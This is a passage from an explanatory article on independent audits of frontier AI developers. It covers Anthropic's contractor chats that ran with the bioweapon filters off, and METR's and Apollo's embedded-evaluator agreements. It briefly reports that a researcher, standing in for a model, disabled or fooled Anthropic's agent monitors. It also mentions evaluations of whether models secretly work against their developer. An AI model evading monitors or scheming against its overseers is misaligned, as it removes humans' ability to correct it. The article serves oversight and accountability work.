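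That is a serious reason, because a method that doubles the speed of AI research would be both valuable and dangerous in a competitor's hands. But it also means the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so a sceptical reader can at least see how much is missing.

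### The contractors whose filters were off

Anthropic found its most serious known safeguard failure itself. Contractors talk to its models and rate their answers on "human feedback platforms", and Anthropic uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's August risk report, says about 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

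The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the conversations that the filters should have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an amateur who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

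Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. The review is reassuring but not conclusive, because it couldn't catch misuse in conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

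The discovery also undermined an earlier risk assessment. In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" without considering the feedback platforms. In August it retroactively raised that rating to "low". It deserves credit for publicly correcting an error that no outsider had noticed. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

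### Would an audit have found the gap sooner?

METR reviewed Anthropic's documents for part of those eleven months and didn't find the gap. But it was studying sabotage and automated research, and it stated that it hadn't reviewed the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Someone testing Claude as an ordinary customer wouldn't have found the gap either, since it affected only the feedback platforms.

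A careless compliance audit could have missed it too, because the contractors' conversations never reached the log. An auditor who picked flagged conversations from the log and checked how staff handled them might have found nothing wrong.

Two simple tests would have done better. An auditor could have asked for a list of every route people use to reach the model, then used each one to send a harmless prompt designed to trigger the filter. Or the auditor could have compared the number of exchanges the machines handled with the number the filters screened, which would have shown a gap of about 400,000 a day. An audit of the biological safeguards that began with either test in the summer of 2025 would probably have found the problem within weeks.

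Anthropic's own staff could have run both tests, but the people who built the system may never think to check whether the filters run everywhere. An auditor has no reason to assume they do. Another METR exercise shows how useful this attitude can be. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

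Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust couldn't have ordered an audit in time, because it only gained the power to demand one in April 2026, the month the gap closed. The Next Web noted that the Trust still hadn't used that power when the August report came out. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, as a trustee, he would at minimum request a review of the next report. Anthropic's warning about similar unknown problems gives the trustees a good reason to request one.

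For an unusual internal check on the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called one section more reassuring than the record supported. The review also objected that Anthropic had cut every detail of an incident it considered among the most informative. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but still kept the incident secret, which the model had no power to change.

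### Claims that need an auditor with access

Outside reviewers can check some of a developer's claims using public material, but other checks require the developer to grant access. The following table separates the two.

| Claim | What anyone can check | What an auditor with access could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Try requests through the public service | Try the routes that the public can't use |
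| Progress isn't speeding up | Compare released models | Include models the company hasn't released |
| The weights are secure | Read what the company discloses about its security | Try to steal a copy, and compare the copies on the machines with the official list |
| The list of incidents is complete | Compare it with reports from victims and the press | Search the raw records, including those of systems that nobody monitors |
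| Affiliates follow the group's rules | Very little | Compare the transfer log with what is on the affiliates' machines |

METR's acceleration study shows how much the second row can matter. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument no longer worked once METR added the unreleased models. Public data can also correct private data. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's older figures were too low.

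The claim that an incident list is complete is the hardest of these to verify. One missing incident shows that the list is incomplete, but an outsider who finds none has proved little unless she knows how hard anyone looked. For this reason, METR advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into collecting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

Outside reviewers can also look inside several competing companies, which a developer can't do itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's promises to delay dangerous models depend partly on how well its competitors protect theirs, so it needs an outside reviewer to assess those protections.

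### The case against relying on auditors

Critics' first concern is evaluators' financial ties to AI developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A firm that hopes to sell more services with Anthropic has an obvious reason to assess it leniently. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

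Donations can remove part of the problem. METR took no payment for its acceleration study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a well-funded nonprofit still needs the company's permission to do a review, and the company can choose a more lenient reviewer next time. Anthropic has proposed having a government assign reviewers at random, which would address this more thoroughly.

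There are also very few qualified reviewers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right if the job is to vouch for the whole company. A small team can do much more with a narrow question, as METR did with the survey. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a developer states specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove each one true or false. But the developer may not make a claim about the thing that is going wrong. Anthropic's February report, for example, made no claim about the feedback platforms.

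Each outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company machines. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An auditor can also test how well a developer protects its weights without taking a copy of them.

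Finally, an audit may check paperwork rather than safety. An auditor could truthfully certify that Anthropic published its February report on time and followed its procedure for writing it, while the filters were off for 50,000 people. The public might then trust the company more than it would without an audit.

One remedy is to state how deep each audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if a developer tries to deceive its auditor. A company that had bought a short review of its documents couldn't present it as proof that its models were safe. The levels could also help with the shortage of auditors, because developers of less capable models could have a lighter check while the experts concentrated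 on the most dangerous systems. But a level only describes how thorough an audit was within its scope, and even the deepest audit of sabotage risk would not have assessed the biology filters, so the certificate also has to say what the auditor examined.

### Embedded evaluators by December 2026

On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed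 having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic softened its position within days, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares some of the terms, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

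| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow cuts, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
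| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect secrets, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, at OpenAI | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

OpenAI's fourth evaluator is Transluce. OpenAI also plans to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. METR would set its own priorities, but only within that run.

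Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise. The terms support him, because OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs, whereas METR's team at Anthropic can investigate a problem across most of the company. Apollo's assignment is to find out whether models secretly work against their developer, and a team with that assignment would have little reason to examine a contractor platform where somebody had switched off the filters.

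Anthropic's arrangement is also at an early stage. In October, the company was still in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's November study doesn't show how well the embedded team works, because the study began earlier and was separate, according to McCandlish.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

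Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not that the monitor had been off.
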